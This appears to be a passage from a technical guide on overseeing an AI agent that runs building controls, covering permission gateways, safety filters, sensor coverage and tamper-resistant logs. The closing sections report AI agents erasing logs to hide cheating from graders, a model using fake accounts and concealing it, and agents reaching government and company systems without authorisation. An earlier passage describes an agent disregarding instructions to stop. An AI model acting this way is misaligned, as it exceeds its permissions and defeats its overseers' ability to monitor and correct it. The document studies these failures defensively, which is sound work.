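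The automatic updates bring back the problem that enforcement was meant to solve. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a result containing planted text may lead the update step to relax the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues treat the general problem as unsolved. Clearing the agent's memory before setting new permissions is secure, but the agent then loses track of its work. Facility owners would do better with fixed, hand-written rules. These can also contain errors, though Progent includes tools that check for mistyped and overlapping conditions.

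Ji and colleagues argue that Progent and similar systems mostly address simple planted instructions and often check one tool call at a time. Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, which enforces fixed rules that the programs it controls cannot override. The owner labels every agent, tool and database, for example as sensitive or untrusted. SEAgent then tracks how information flows between them and can allow an action, block it or ask the user. At the station, a rule could block any flow of information from a visitor's message to a laboratory door, however many agents it passes through.

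Ji and colleagues report that no attack from InjecAgent or AgentDojo, two public collections of attacks on agents, succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34 percent fewer and blocked up to 20 percent of legitimate actions in tasks that needed several tools.

The researchers assume, however, that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its permissions only when hostile input prompts it to. This leaves out mistakes, such as an agent wrongly concluding that a wing is empty. Mistakes may well be the more common danger at a sealed station.

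Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, make almost the opposite assumption and treat the model as a highly capable adversary. Their system translates each proposed action into a mathematical statement. A program called a solver then checks whether the action and the safety rules can both hold, and the system blocks the action if they can't. For example, the system would refuse any command that would bring the laboratory's extraction too close to supply, because the command would contradict the combined limit. The system also keeps track of earlier actions, so it can catch an agent that splits a forbidden change into small steps, such as ten successive reductions of 10 percent.

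Wu and colleagues tested it on a multi-step financial transfer and on a 12-round attempt to take data out of a simulated company. They report no successful attacks and no wrongly blocked actions, but two scenarios are a small test. The core calculation took an average of 0.44 milliseconds. The proof holds only if every action passes through the checker, nobody tampers with the checker, and the mathematical description matches the real system.

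That last condition is much harder to meet in a building than in a bank. Payment software can read the account balance directly because the balance is a record in software, but a gateway has to rely on a sensor for the airflow, and the sensor may be wrong. The method also depends on each action having one definite result, whereas a damper may stick halfway.

Physical effects can also bypass the links that these systems track. When a robot vacuum cleaner passes a motion sensor and this causes a front door to unlock, no agent has sent a message about the door. A graph of messages and tool calls would probably show no connection between the vacuum cleaner and the door.

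Refusing a command is also riskier in a building than in an email system, where blocking a message changes nothing. Suppose the agent closes one of two dampers that supply a workshop, intending to open the other, and the gateway refuses the second command. The workshop now gets less air than before the agent started. The gateway should therefore check linked changes together before it carries out the first.

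### An agent and its operators behind the same interlocks

The coating-machine experiment, which Penkov and colleagues described in September 2026, shows what enforcement can do on real equipment. Their machine uses magnetron sputtering, in which a plasma in a vacuum chamber knocks atoms off a solid target, and the atoms settle as a thin film. The agent had to make an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent ran first on Claude Opus 5 and then on Claude Fable 5.1.

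The agent wrote recipes in the machine's own language and submitted them to the control software. Its key determined what it could do there. Each key level in this table includes all the permissions of the levels above it.

| Key | What it adds | Tools added |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Inspecting the machine, its alarms and its logs | 12 |
| Recipe | Checking, uploading, starting and aborting recipes | 4 |
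| Manual | Commanding a device directly | 1 |

The agent had a Recipe key, so it could command devices only through a recipe. The control software re-checked the key at every command. The owner could also cap the permission level for the whole installation, which reduced any higher key to that level. The agent's commands passed through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels. A separate controller ran the vacuum system, which the workstation could monitor but not command.

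When the agent and the operator share the same interlocks, engineers have only one set to test and the agent has no less protected way to control the machine. But the panels were designed for an operator who could see the machine. In the first run, no plasma formed, and the agent couldn't tell because its power-supply reading was out of date. A researcher noticed and ordered it to abort. In the next run, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the agent's recipe ran to the end on an empty holder. The machine had no sensor for the glass, so no interlock could have stopped the run.

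The control software also approved a recipe that made bad mirrors. The first two had layer pairs about 20 percent too thick, mainly because carbon was building up about 30 percent faster than the laboratory's records indicated. The agent then used X-ray measurements of the mirrors to correct its recipe. The next two were off target by 2.26 and 0.79 percent, within the 3 percent tolerance the researchers had set in advance.

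Penkov and colleagues acknowledge that their safety layer has no model of the process. It can check that a recipe is well formed, but not that the recipe will produce a good mirror. To judge the mirrors, they relied on measurements that people entered in records the agent couldn't alter. A facility owner should do the same with air quality, because permitted ventilation commands can still leave a room stuffy.

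The enforcement also depended on correct records. Before the chamber runs, a researcher found that the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the machine's configuration. A correct recipe could therefore have opened the wrong valve, and the safety layer could not have detected the error. Some settings were also missing. Nobody had defined a safe state for a pause, so when a fault paused a recipe, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing.

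In one episode, the control software refused three uploads because an operator had left it in local mode, which excludes remote users. The agent's instructions told it to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether remote mode had returned. The software's restriction held even though the agent didn't follow its instructions. However, some of the laboratory's rules, including limits on how fast the power could rise and how long a run could last, existed only as instructions, so the operator had to apply them.

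Nobody deliberately attacked the safety layer, and Penkov and colleagues don't claim it would resist a determined attempt. They contrast this with a trapped-ion experiment in which another team ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own safety filter. That filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a control set, but the attacks showed that the part that inspects code before it runs could be evaded. Similar attacks on the coating machine might well have found weaknesses too.

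Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, which is a reason for caution. However, he and his colleagues disclose this and list 16 defects in the equipment and software. They attribute none of these defects to the agent and list its poor decisions separately. The experiment scored only four mirrors, all from one machine, so it is better evidence of how such an interface can fail than of how often it does.

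### Safety filters from control theory

Control engineers know how to add the missing model of the process. A runtime safety filter predicts how a command will affect the plant and changes or blocks the command if it would put the plant in a dangerous state.

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey ways to combine language models with conventional control. They recommend keeping the language model at the supervisory level, above a fast conventional controller that keeps the plant stable. The language model's outputs pass through a safety filter before they reach the controller. If the language model fails to answer, the controller keeps the last setting it received, so that setting also needs an expiry time at the station.

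One common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a measure of how far the plant is from its limit. The filter lets the plant approach the limit, but more and more slowly. For carbon dioxide in one of the station's cabins, the rule might be:

permitted rise per hour = 2 × (limit − current level)

The filter then needs a model of the cabin to work out how much air satisfies the rule:

minimum airflow = (carbon dioxide added per hour − cabin volume × permitted rise per hour) ÷ (current concentration − concentration of the incoming air)

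Take the 12-cubic-metre cabin with one occupant, incoming air at 1,000 ppm and a limit of 2,500 ppm. (The factor of 2 is invented, like the cabin.)

| Carbon dioxide in the cabin | Permitted rise per hour | Minimum airflow, cubic metres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ppm | 2,000 ppm | 0 |
| 2,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 6 |
| 2,250 ppm | 500 ppm | 9.6 |
| 2,500 ppm | 0 | 12 |

The agent can save more energy than it could under a fixed minimum, because the filter requires little airflow while the cabin air is fresh. If the model is accurate, the level never exceeds 2,500 ppm.

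But if a second person is in the cabin, carbon dioxide enters the air at twice the rate used in the model. If the agent always supplied the minimum air, the level would settle at about 3,250 ppm, and the filter would approve every command. A faulty sensor is worse, because if it sticks at 1,500 ppm, the filter will let the agent shut off the air completely, and the level will rise by 1,500 ppm an hour with one occupant. A filter for sputtering can fail in the same way. If it had used the laboratory's recorded carbon rate, it would have approved the recipe for the first two mirrors.

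The language model's own errors are even harder to model mathematically. Du and Chan show that if the fast controller can tolerate limited disturbances and the language model's errors stay within a known limit, the plant should stay close to its target. They call this a design template rather than a theorem, and consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. It is hard to see how an owner would establish that limit for a language model that reads work orders and camera images.

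For the cabin, the fixed minimum airflow is the better protection, because it works without a carbon dioxide sensor or an estimate of the current level. A filter is more useful where fixed limits would block too many harmless commands and an error in the filter's model would only cause discomfort or waste money. For example, the station's owner might use a filter to decide how far the agent can let an empty workshop cool overnight and still have it warm by morning.

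## Finding what the sensors and cameras do not cover

Limits and safety filters that rely on a measurement stop protecting people when the measurement is missing or wrong. The supervisory screen at the invented station covers only installed equipment, so it can't show a leak in a room without a sensor, and it displays a wrong reading the same way as a right one. During such a leak, the screen might show all 1,200 control points connected and no active alarms, and the crew would probably conclude that all was well.

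Monitoring coverage is the share of places, faults or actions that monitoring would detect, so a figure for it is meaningless until somebody states what it is a share of. A facility with every installed device connected can still miss a hazard for any of these reasons:

- There is no sensor in the place where the hazard arises.
- The sensor measures a proxy, which usually changes along with the hazard but sometimes doesn't.
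- The sensor has failed but shows a plausible value.
- The alarm doesn't reach anyone who can act on it.

Owners need to keep these apart because the remedies differ. Another sensor won't help if the alarm sounds in an empty office.

### A room without a sensor

*Fatal Liquid Nitrogen Release at Foundation Food Group* (2023), an investigation report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes how liquid nitrogen overflowed from a freezer at a food plant in Gainesville, Georgia, on 28 January 2021. The nitrogen turned to gas and built up in a partly enclosed room with no mechanical ventilation. Two maintenance workers who had been trying to fix the freezer suffocated. Nobody noticed for 30 to 60 minutes, until a colleague went to look for them and saw a cloud of vapour four to five feet high.

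The freezer had a tube that measured the level of the liquid nitrogen. Somebody had probably bent it during maintenance, so it could no longer measure or control the level. The room had no air monitor to detect the lack of oxygen, shut off the nitrogen and warn people to leave.

This gap is easy to overlook because engineers install many sensors to run equipment. The freezer needs a level measurement to work, but not an oxygen measurement in the room. Reviewing the list of existing control points won't reveal the gap, because a missing sensor isn't on it. The owner has to start from the hazards and ask what would detect each one in every place it could arise.

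A sensor's position within the room matters too. A detector near the ceiling might have responded late to a cloud that was only four or five feet high. At the station, a carbon dioxide sensor beside the supply vent would mostly measure the incoming air and make the room seem fresher than it is.

### A sensor that measures a proxy

Carbon dioxide is a convenient proxy for stale air because people breathe it out. But if nitrogen leaks into the station's laboratory and replaces half the air, oxygen falls from 21 to 10.5 percent, which is dangerously low, and carbon dioxide falls from 1,000 to 500 ppm. An agent that judged the air by its carbon dioxide would conclude that the air had improved, and might reduce the ventilation to save energy.

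Eight people lived for two years from September 1991 in Biosphere 2, a sealed glass structure in Arizona. *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) reports that oxygen there fell gradually from 20.9 percent to about 14.4 percent in some 475 days. The main cause was soil microbes, which used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it.

Microbes that use oxygen give off a similar amount of carbon dioxide, so one might have expected carbon dioxide to rise by several percentage points. It stayed well below 1 percent, largely because the bare concrete inside the building absorbed it. The staff discovered the decline in oxygen because they measured oxygen directly. If they had measured only carbon dioxide, they might have noticed that the air was somewhat stale, but not that nearly a third of the oxygen was gone.

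Biosphere 2 exchanged less than 10 percent of its air with the outside each year. Dempster calculated how the oxygen level would have looked in a leakier building, and found that a leak of as little as 1 percent a day would have hidden the decline. A rough version of the sum shows why. In a leaky building, the oxygen level settles where the leak brings in as much oxygen as the microbes remove:

shortfall in oxygen = oxygen lost per day ÷ share of the air exchanged per day

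Oxygen fell by about 140 ppm a day on average. Dividing this by 0.01 gives a shortfall of 14,000 ppm, or 1.4 percentage points, so oxygen would have settled at about 19.5 percent.

The leak would also have kept the occupants safe, so in most buildings a hidden process like this does no harm. That may change when somebody seals the windows or an agent cuts the supply of outside air to save energy. A proxy that worked for years can then mislead, even though nobody has touched the sensor.

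### A failed sensor that shows a plausible value

People usually notice when a sensor sends no data or shows an impossible temperature, but they are much less likely to notice a wrong reading within the normal range.

In March 2005, workers starting up a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, three relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack, and the explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

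Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* puts the level in the tower shortly before the accident at 158 feet, compared with a normal level of 6½ feet. The operators didn't know it was that high. The level transmitter's calibration used a setting from old data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975. False instrument readings and poor communication contributed to an operator's decision to keep the drain valve closed.

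The operators therefore had a sensor in the right place, meant to measure the right quantity. A routine calibration against the same data sheets would have left the error in place. To find it, someone would have needed a separate measurement or a comparison of how much liquid had entered and left the tower.

### How long faults stay hidden

Safety engineers use a simple formula to estimate how often a sensor will have a hidden fault at the moment it matters. Suppose the station's carbon dioxide sensors develop dangerous faults, meaning faults that would stop them from detecting high carbon dioxide, at a rate of 2 per million hours. The electronics check themselves and catch 90 percent of these faults immediately, for example when a wire breaks. That share is the sensor's diagnostic coverage. The remaining faults, which arise at a rate of 2 per 10 million hours, stay hidden until somebody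 tests the sensor. (All the rates are invented.)

A fault may begin just after a test or just before the next one, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval between tests. This gives:

average probability of failure on demand = hidden faults per hour × hours between tests ÷ 2

If the sensor is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the probability that it fails on demand, meaning when it is needed, is 0.00088, or about one in 1,100. Without the self-checks, the probability would be ten times as high.

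The formula assumes that the yearly test finds every hidden fault, but real tests are often less thorough. A technician may send an artificial signal to the controller, for instance, which tests the wiring and the alarm but not the part of the sensor that responds to gas. If the test misses a fifth of the faults, those faults remain until somebody replaces the sensor, perhaps after ten years. The two groups then have to be added:

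- **Faults the yearly test finds:** 0.8 × 0.00088 = 0.0007
- **Faults it misses for ten years:** 0.2 × 0.0088 = 0.0018

The total is 0.0025, nearly three times the original figure, and about 70 percent of it comes from the one-fifth of faults that the test misses. Improving the test may reduce the total more than repeating it more often.

| Test at the invented station | Average probability of failure on demand |
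|---|---|
| Yearly, finds every hidden fault | 0.00088 |
| Yearly, finds four-fifths | 0.0025 |
| Every six months, finds four-fifths | 0.0021 |
| Yearly, finds nine-tenths | 0.0017 |

If all 800 of the station's read-only points were sensors with this 0.0025 probability of a hidden fault, about two of them would be faulty at any given time, and the screen would not show which two.

The formula also covers only faults that arise at random and at a steady rate. It doesn't apply to the Texas City transmitter, which was wrong from the day somebody entered the setting, or to a sensor installed in the wrong room. An owner should therefore expect the real figure to be higher than 0.0025.

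### An alarm that reaches nobody

An alarm can fail to sound, as one did at Texas City. It can also sound in an empty room, or reach people who don't know what it means.

The nitrogen accident in Georgia became much worse for that last reason. After the colleague reported the cloud, managers began to evacuate the building, but at least 14 other employees, including managers, then went towards the freezer room to investigate or to rescue people. Four of them died, and three others and a firefighter were seriously injured. CSB found that the company had not trained or drilled its staff for a nitrogen release, and that they could not recognise air with too little oxygen. They knew something was wrong but did not realise that going into the room could kill them. An alarm with a "do not enter" sign might well have saved them.

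The company had also left the post responsible for safety management vacant for more than a year. If a facility sends its alarms to a named job rather than to whoever is on duty, a vacancy in that job could leave nobody receiving them, even without any technical fault.

The path from the sensor to a person is often the weakest part of the monitoring. Suppose an alarm at the station has to pass through a controller, a network switch, a server, a radio transmitter and a pager, and each works 99 percent of the time. All five work at once about 95 percent of the time. If the crew member who receives the alarm responds correctly nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds about 86 percent of the time. These figures are invented too, except that one failure in ten is HSE's usual assumption for an operator. A sensor that fails one time in 400 is hardly worth improving when the chain that carries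 its alarm fails about one time in seven.

A lack of alarms can mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm server has crashed. One solution is a heartbeat, a regular message that confirms the alarm path is working. A separate device with its own battery sounds a buzzer if the message stops. The agent should not be involved in sending the heartbeat, because it might keep sending it after the alarm server has stopped.

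### What camera coverage means

A claim that cameras cover 80 percent of a building could refer to quite different things.

- **Coverage by area** is the share of rooms or floor space in view of a camera.
- **Coverage by route** is the share of paths to a protected place that pass a camera.
- **Coverage by hours** is the share of time when the camera supplies a usable, current picture of the place it is supposed to show.

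The Louvre theft shows how far these can differ. On 19 October 2025, thieves stole crown jewels valued at €88 million (Connor, 2025, *Louvre heist a 'deafening wake-up call'*). They reached a window of the museum's Apollo Gallery on a truck-mounted lift and escaped within minutes, according to the broadcaster KATC.

France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, began examining the Louvre in 2024. Its report, *L'établissement public du musée du Louvre* (2025), gives the number of cameras in the exhibition rooms and, more usefully, the number of rooms with at least one camera.

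| Part of the museum | Rooms | Cameras, 2019 | Cameras, 2024 | Rooms with a camera, 2019 | Rooms with a camera, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sully wing | 181 | 87 | 119 | 67 | 74 |
| Denon wing | 99 | 115 | 148 | 50 | 61 |
| Richelieu wing | 182 | 57 | 75 | 40 | 45 |
| Napoléon area | 3 | 35 | 90 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 465 | 294 | 432 | 160 | 183 |

The number of cameras in the museum rose by 47 percent in five years, but the share of rooms with a camera rose only from 34 to 39 percent. Of the 138 additional cameras, 55 went to the Napoléon area, whose three rooms already had cameras. The museum mostly installed cameras when it was renovating a room anyway, rather than choosing rooms by risk.

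Even 39 percent may overstate coverage, because a room counts as equipped if it has one camera, however much of the room that camera misses. In one renovated gallery, the new display cases were not transparent enough for video surveillance, and the museum had to pay to modify them.

The jewels were in the Denon wing, which had the best coverage of the three wings, with cameras in 62 percent of its rooms. But the thieves came from outside, and according to testimony at the French National Assembly, there were few outdoor cameras and only one of the two near their route was active. A map showing which rooms had cameras would not have shown either problem.

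According to the same testimony, the alarms worked properly, going off within two seconds at the window and instantly in the display cases. Better cameras might have alerted the guards while the thieves were still setting up the lift, but nobody can be sure that this would have stopped them.

A security audit in early 2017 found that the museum's protection equipment, including video surveillance, was ageing and unsuitable, and called for action by the end of that year. The Cour des comptes found that the museum didn't invite bids for the work until December 2024 and expected to finish it only in 2032. A later hearing at the Assemblée nationale discussed a culture ministry inspection's finding that knowledge was lost when the museum's management changed, which can leave a written warning with no one to receive it.

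### Frozen pictures and cameras that point elsewhere

When a camera stops sending new images, the last one may stay on the screen. If it shows an empty corridor at night, nobody watching will notice a difference. The clock in the corner of the picture is not a reliable check, because the recording software may add it afterwards and keep it running over a frozen image. Comparing successive images is a better check. Live pictures vary slightly, even in an empty room, so several identical ones in a row suggest a fault. A small flashing lamp in view of the camera makes this check more reliable.

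An inventory may also overstate what movable cameras cover. A camera that switches between three doors covers each for only about a third of the time, even if the inventory lists all three as covered. The station's cameras return to their normal position after five minutes, but an agent that keeps moving one could leave a door out of view for most of the night.

Short outages can matter more than their length suggests if they are predictable. A camera that works 90 percent of the time is out for 2.4 hours a day. An intruder has a one in ten chance of arriving during an outage if the outages are random, but anyone who knows that the camera restarts at 2 a.m. every night can avoid it entirely. Several cameras along a route help only if they fail independently, because a fault in a shared server or power supply can disable them all.

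### What an agent adds

An agent can make gaps in monitoring harder to notice by filling them in with plausible estimates. Suppose the carbon dioxide sensor in one of the station's cabins goes offline from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. To complete its morning report, the agent estimates a level of about 1,000 ppm from the other cabins and previous nights. If the fan had also stopped while somebody was asleep with the door closed, the level would have reached about 7,000 ppm by 5 a.m., but the report would still show about 1,000 ppm.

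Older software has a milder version of this problem, since many systems keep displaying the last value they received. A flat line on a graph looks odd to an experienced operator, but an agent could produce a curve that rises and falls as it would on a normal night. Estimates can be useful, so the owner needn't ban them. The database should store them separately from measurements, under a label the agent cannot change, and no alarm or permission should treat an estimate as a measurement.

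CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check an AI system's outputs against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors and human senses. Staff can use their senses to check a noisy motor, but relying on them to detect nitrogen could be fatal because people can't smell it. Anyone checking the laboratory's air needs a portable oxygen meter.

The agencies also want owners to know how often the AI system raises false alarms and misses real problems, and how its false alarms compare with the number of real events. As with the solvent spill, false alarms can far outnumber real events when the events are rare. In an invented example, the station's agent checks 100,000 camera images for blocked exits, and 100 of them show one. If it detects 90 percent of the blocked exits and wrongly reports 1 percent of the clear ones, it raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. The crew would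 find a clear exit 11 times out of 12 and might soon stop checking the alarms. The ten blocked exits that the agent missed would not appear in any count unless somebody looked for them separately.

An agent that controls the monitoring can also create gaps in coverage. The agent at the station might dim the lights in a corridor to save power, leaving the camera there with a black picture. It might make a sensor report less often to save storage, and miss a brief peak. Or it might turn a camera towards the places with the most recorded incidents. Fewer incidents would then be recorded in the other places, making them look safer than they are.

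If the agent controls both a damper and the camera that shows who is in the room, one mistake about the room can affect both. The owner should therefore keep at least one measurement of each important effect outside the agent's control. In practice this means a fixed camera with its own light at each critical door, and sensors whose position, calibration and reporting rate the agent cannot change.

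Attackers also have reason to target the monitoring. At another hearing in the Assemblée nationale, a former senior official predicted that burglars would turn to cyberattacks, because disabling the Louvre's surveillance or command post would make it much easier to get in than breaking a window. If an agent has permission to switch off cameras, an attacker could disable them through the agent without breaking into the camera system.

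### Checking the coverage

An owner can look for gaps in sensor and camera coverage before giving the agent any commands, and should look again after a renovation or a change in how people use the building.

The owner first maps hazards to sensors, taking the hazards from the hazard analysis and listing the places during a walk through the building. For each hazard in each place, the owner records which sensor would detect it, whether that sensor measures the hazard itself or a proxy, who receives the alarm, and when somebody last tested the whole path from sensor to recipient. The map for the station might include these invented entries.

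| Hazard and place | What would detect it | Last full test | Status to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much carbon dioxide, cabin 7 | Carbon dioxide sensor in the cabin | 3 months ago | Normal |
| Too little oxygen, laboratory | Nothing | Never | Unknown |
| Smoke, storeroom wing | Smoke detector | 14 months ago, overdue | Unknown |
| Person left in the storeroom wing | Motion sensor, which may miss someone sitting still | 2 months ago | Unknown when it detects no movement |
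| Blocked exit, main corridor | Movable camera | 1 month ago | Normal only while the camera points at the exit |

Next, the owner introduces test faults. A technician releases test gas at the sensor, disconnects a cable, holds a reading at a constant plausible value, or covers a camera, and records whether a person found out and how long it took. Some tests should take place at night, and the agent should not be told about them in advance. Before disabling a safety sensor, even briefly, the technician needs a temporary replacement in the room.

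If the crew detect 16 of 20 test faults, the measured coverage is 80 percent. Even if they detect all 20, the system could still be missing up to about 14 percent of faults of the same kind. The tests provide no information about kinds of fault that nobody introduced.

Comparing independent measurements can reveal some of what the sensors miss. The station's 20 occupants should produce about 360 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. Suppose the removal unit is collecting only 250 litres an hour, while the air sensors show a steady level. The missing 110 litres should raise the level by 55 ppm an hour, or more than 1,300 ppm a day. The discrepancy is about 31 percent of the expected output, which is more than the 25 percent uncertainty in that estimate, so something is probably wrong. The air sensors may have failed, the removal unit's meter may be inaccurate, or the gas may be going somewhere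 unexpected, as it did in Biosphere 2.

Two level transmitters calibrated from the same outdated sheet would give the same wrong reading, so measuring a different quantity, such as the amount of gas collected, is usually a stronger check than a second transmitter.

Finally, the screen and the agent's reports should show "unknown" separately from "normal". A place counts as normal only if its sensor has passed a full test on schedule, has sent a recent reading, and agrees with any independent measurement. If any of these conditions fails, the status should change to unknown automatically, and the agent should not be able to change it back. If the map has 150 combinations of hazard and place, with two alarms and 30 unknowns, the morning report should give all three numbers, because a reader told only about the two alarms would assume the other 148 are normal.

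A crew that sees 30 unknowns on its list every morning may learn to ignore them. Some are harmless, such as the temperature in an empty storeroom, and the owner can accept those in writing and take them off the list. Each of the others needs a person responsible for it, a deadline, and an interim precaution. For the laboratory without an oxygen sensor, the precaution might be that nobody enters without a portable meter.

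## Finding what the record of the agent's actions leaves out

After finding the building's blind spots, an owner still has to look for gaps in the record of what the agent did. At the invented station, this record comes from the command gateway, which checks the agent's commands before they reach the controllers. If a freezer switches off one night, the crew will search the record for a command from the agent, and if they find none, they will probably blame something else.

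### What each entry should contain

Suppose the agent partly closes a storeroom damper one night. (The entry below is invented, as are all the station's figures in this section.)

| Field | Entry | What it tells the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Comfort agent, with its model version; nobody asked for the change | Who or what sent the command, and for whom |
| Input seen | No movement for 40 minutes; smoke reading 20 seconds old; work order 118 | Why the command may have seemed right |
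| Command sent | 01:10: set the supply damper to 20% open | What the agent tried to do |
| Permission applied | Comfort rule 14, version of 3 May: allowed | Whether the owner had authorised it |
| Value written | 20%, at priority level 14 | What the controller received |
| Physical result | Airflow 180 cubic metres an hour before, 178 a minute later | Whether anything changed |

The last two rows conflict, so the damper has probably stuck. If the record ended with the value the agent wrote, the crew would think the damper was nearly closed.

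The record should include the agent's input, even though it takes up the most space. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, so running it again isn't a reliable way to find out what happened. At 20 kilobytes of text per command, 10,000 commands a month would need only 200 megabytes. Camera images are larger and more private, but the station deletes its footage after 30 days. The gateway should therefore save a copy of any image that led to a door or power command, rather than just a reference to the footage.

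The agent's identity must be distinct from any human's, but the entry should also name anyone who asked for the change.

A list of successful commands is incomplete, so the gateway should also record the commands it refused and the data the agent read, including which cameras it viewed. Omissions are harder to record, because an agent that should have opened a damper during a fire but didn't has sent no command for the gateway to log. The gateway could save the agent's input every ten minutes, even when the agent sends no commands, so that an investigator can see what information the agent had when it did nothing.

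The agencies also want owners to monitor the agent's reasoning and flag any discrepancy between its stated intentions and its actions. The reasoning can help explain a command, but it is poor evidence that the command took effect. The crew need the controller's value and the measured airflow to confirm that.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise owners to run agents in environments without write access to logs. An agent could damage the logs by accident, but in 2026 there were also reports of agents trying to hide what they had done.

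OpenAI found that models in its hacking tests sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used, and it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. According to Anadolu, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Anthropic's Mythos model had used fake accounts to get into a service for attempted cyberattacks, then tried to hide what it had done.

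Both cases involved hacking, and an agent that adjusts heating has much less reason to hide anything. But it has no use for write access to the log, so the owner loses nothing by withholding it.

At the station, the gateway could send each entry through a one-way link to a separate recorder that can add entries but not change them. Numbering the entries would reveal a deletion. The recorder could also give each entry a short code, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, and a crew member could write down the latest code each morning. Anyone who then altered an older entry would have to recalculate every later code, and the recorder's copy of that morning's code would no longer match the written one.

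These measures don't protect against an agent that sends too many requests. If the recorder keeps the latest 100,000 entries, it holds ten months of commands at the station's normal rate. An agent stuck in a loop, sending one request a second, would overwrite them all in 28 hours. The gateway therefore needs to limit how many requests it accepts, and the recorder should raise an alarm when it runs short of space instead of overwriting old entries.

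### A high coverage figure can miss every door

The supplier of the station's door locks runs a maintenance website where its technicians can test the locks. Somebody gave the agent a login so it could check the lock batteries. The website can also unlock doors, and nobody logs the commands sent through it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent's tools "may operate outside of the system's monitoring boundary".

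The agent sends 10,000 commands a month, of which 9,900 go through the gateway and 100 through the portal.

| Subsystem | Commands sent | Commands logged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and ventilation | 6,200 | 6,200 | 100% |
| Lighting | 3,400 | 3,400 | 100% |
| Power | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Doors | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

The gateway records 99 percent of the agent's commands but none of its door commands. The owner may not know that any are missing, because the gateway can only count the commands it receives. A report based on its record would put coverage at 100 percent and list no door commands.

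Suppose reviewers check all 9,900 logged commands and find no violations. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate of violations through the gateway is below about 0.03 percent. That limit does not cover the 100 unlogged door commands sent through the portal. If all 100 were violations, the log would look the same, but the agent's overall violation rate would be 1 percent, over 30 times the limit estimated for the gateway.

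The reviewers could also trust the gateway too much. It has already checked each command against the permission table, so checking again against the same table will nearly always find no violations. They should check the commands against the safety requirements from the hazard analysis, which might reveal that the table permits something it shouldn't.

The owner should therefore report coverage separately for each subsystem and list every route a command can take to reach it. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another as well as the agent's own reports. Two programs that both read the gateway's record wouldn't be independent, since both would miss a command sent through the portal. The door controller's own log could reveal that command, as could a firewall's list of connections from the agent's machine.

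Agents can also start other agents without the operators noticing. The agencies advise comparing the register of authorised agents with the agents actually running.

### How long unauthorised actions went unnoticed in 2026

Three sets of incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long gaps in monitoring can last. They all involved computer systems, not building controls, and the agents ran without some of the safeguards the companies use in their public products.

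Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one of the incidents from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs.

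OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later during a daily check. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems also failed to detect the access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

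Agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about the agents on 19 July, and staff connected them to the intrusion the next day. Somebody had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

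OpenAI had received earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
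- On 5 July, after a shared software server failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

More logging alone would probably not have prevented this, because people had seen the important signs and underestimated them. But the monitoring also had gaps. Many agents shared one login to the server, so its use didn't identify the agent responsible. OpenAI also monitored its models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research tests. This resembles the station's coverage problem, since the monitoring was weakest where the agents had the fewest safeguards.

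OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for. It also limited the outside review it commissioned from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So the review didn't cover the decisions that followed the first two warnings, or the six days between the end of the intrusion and the alert.

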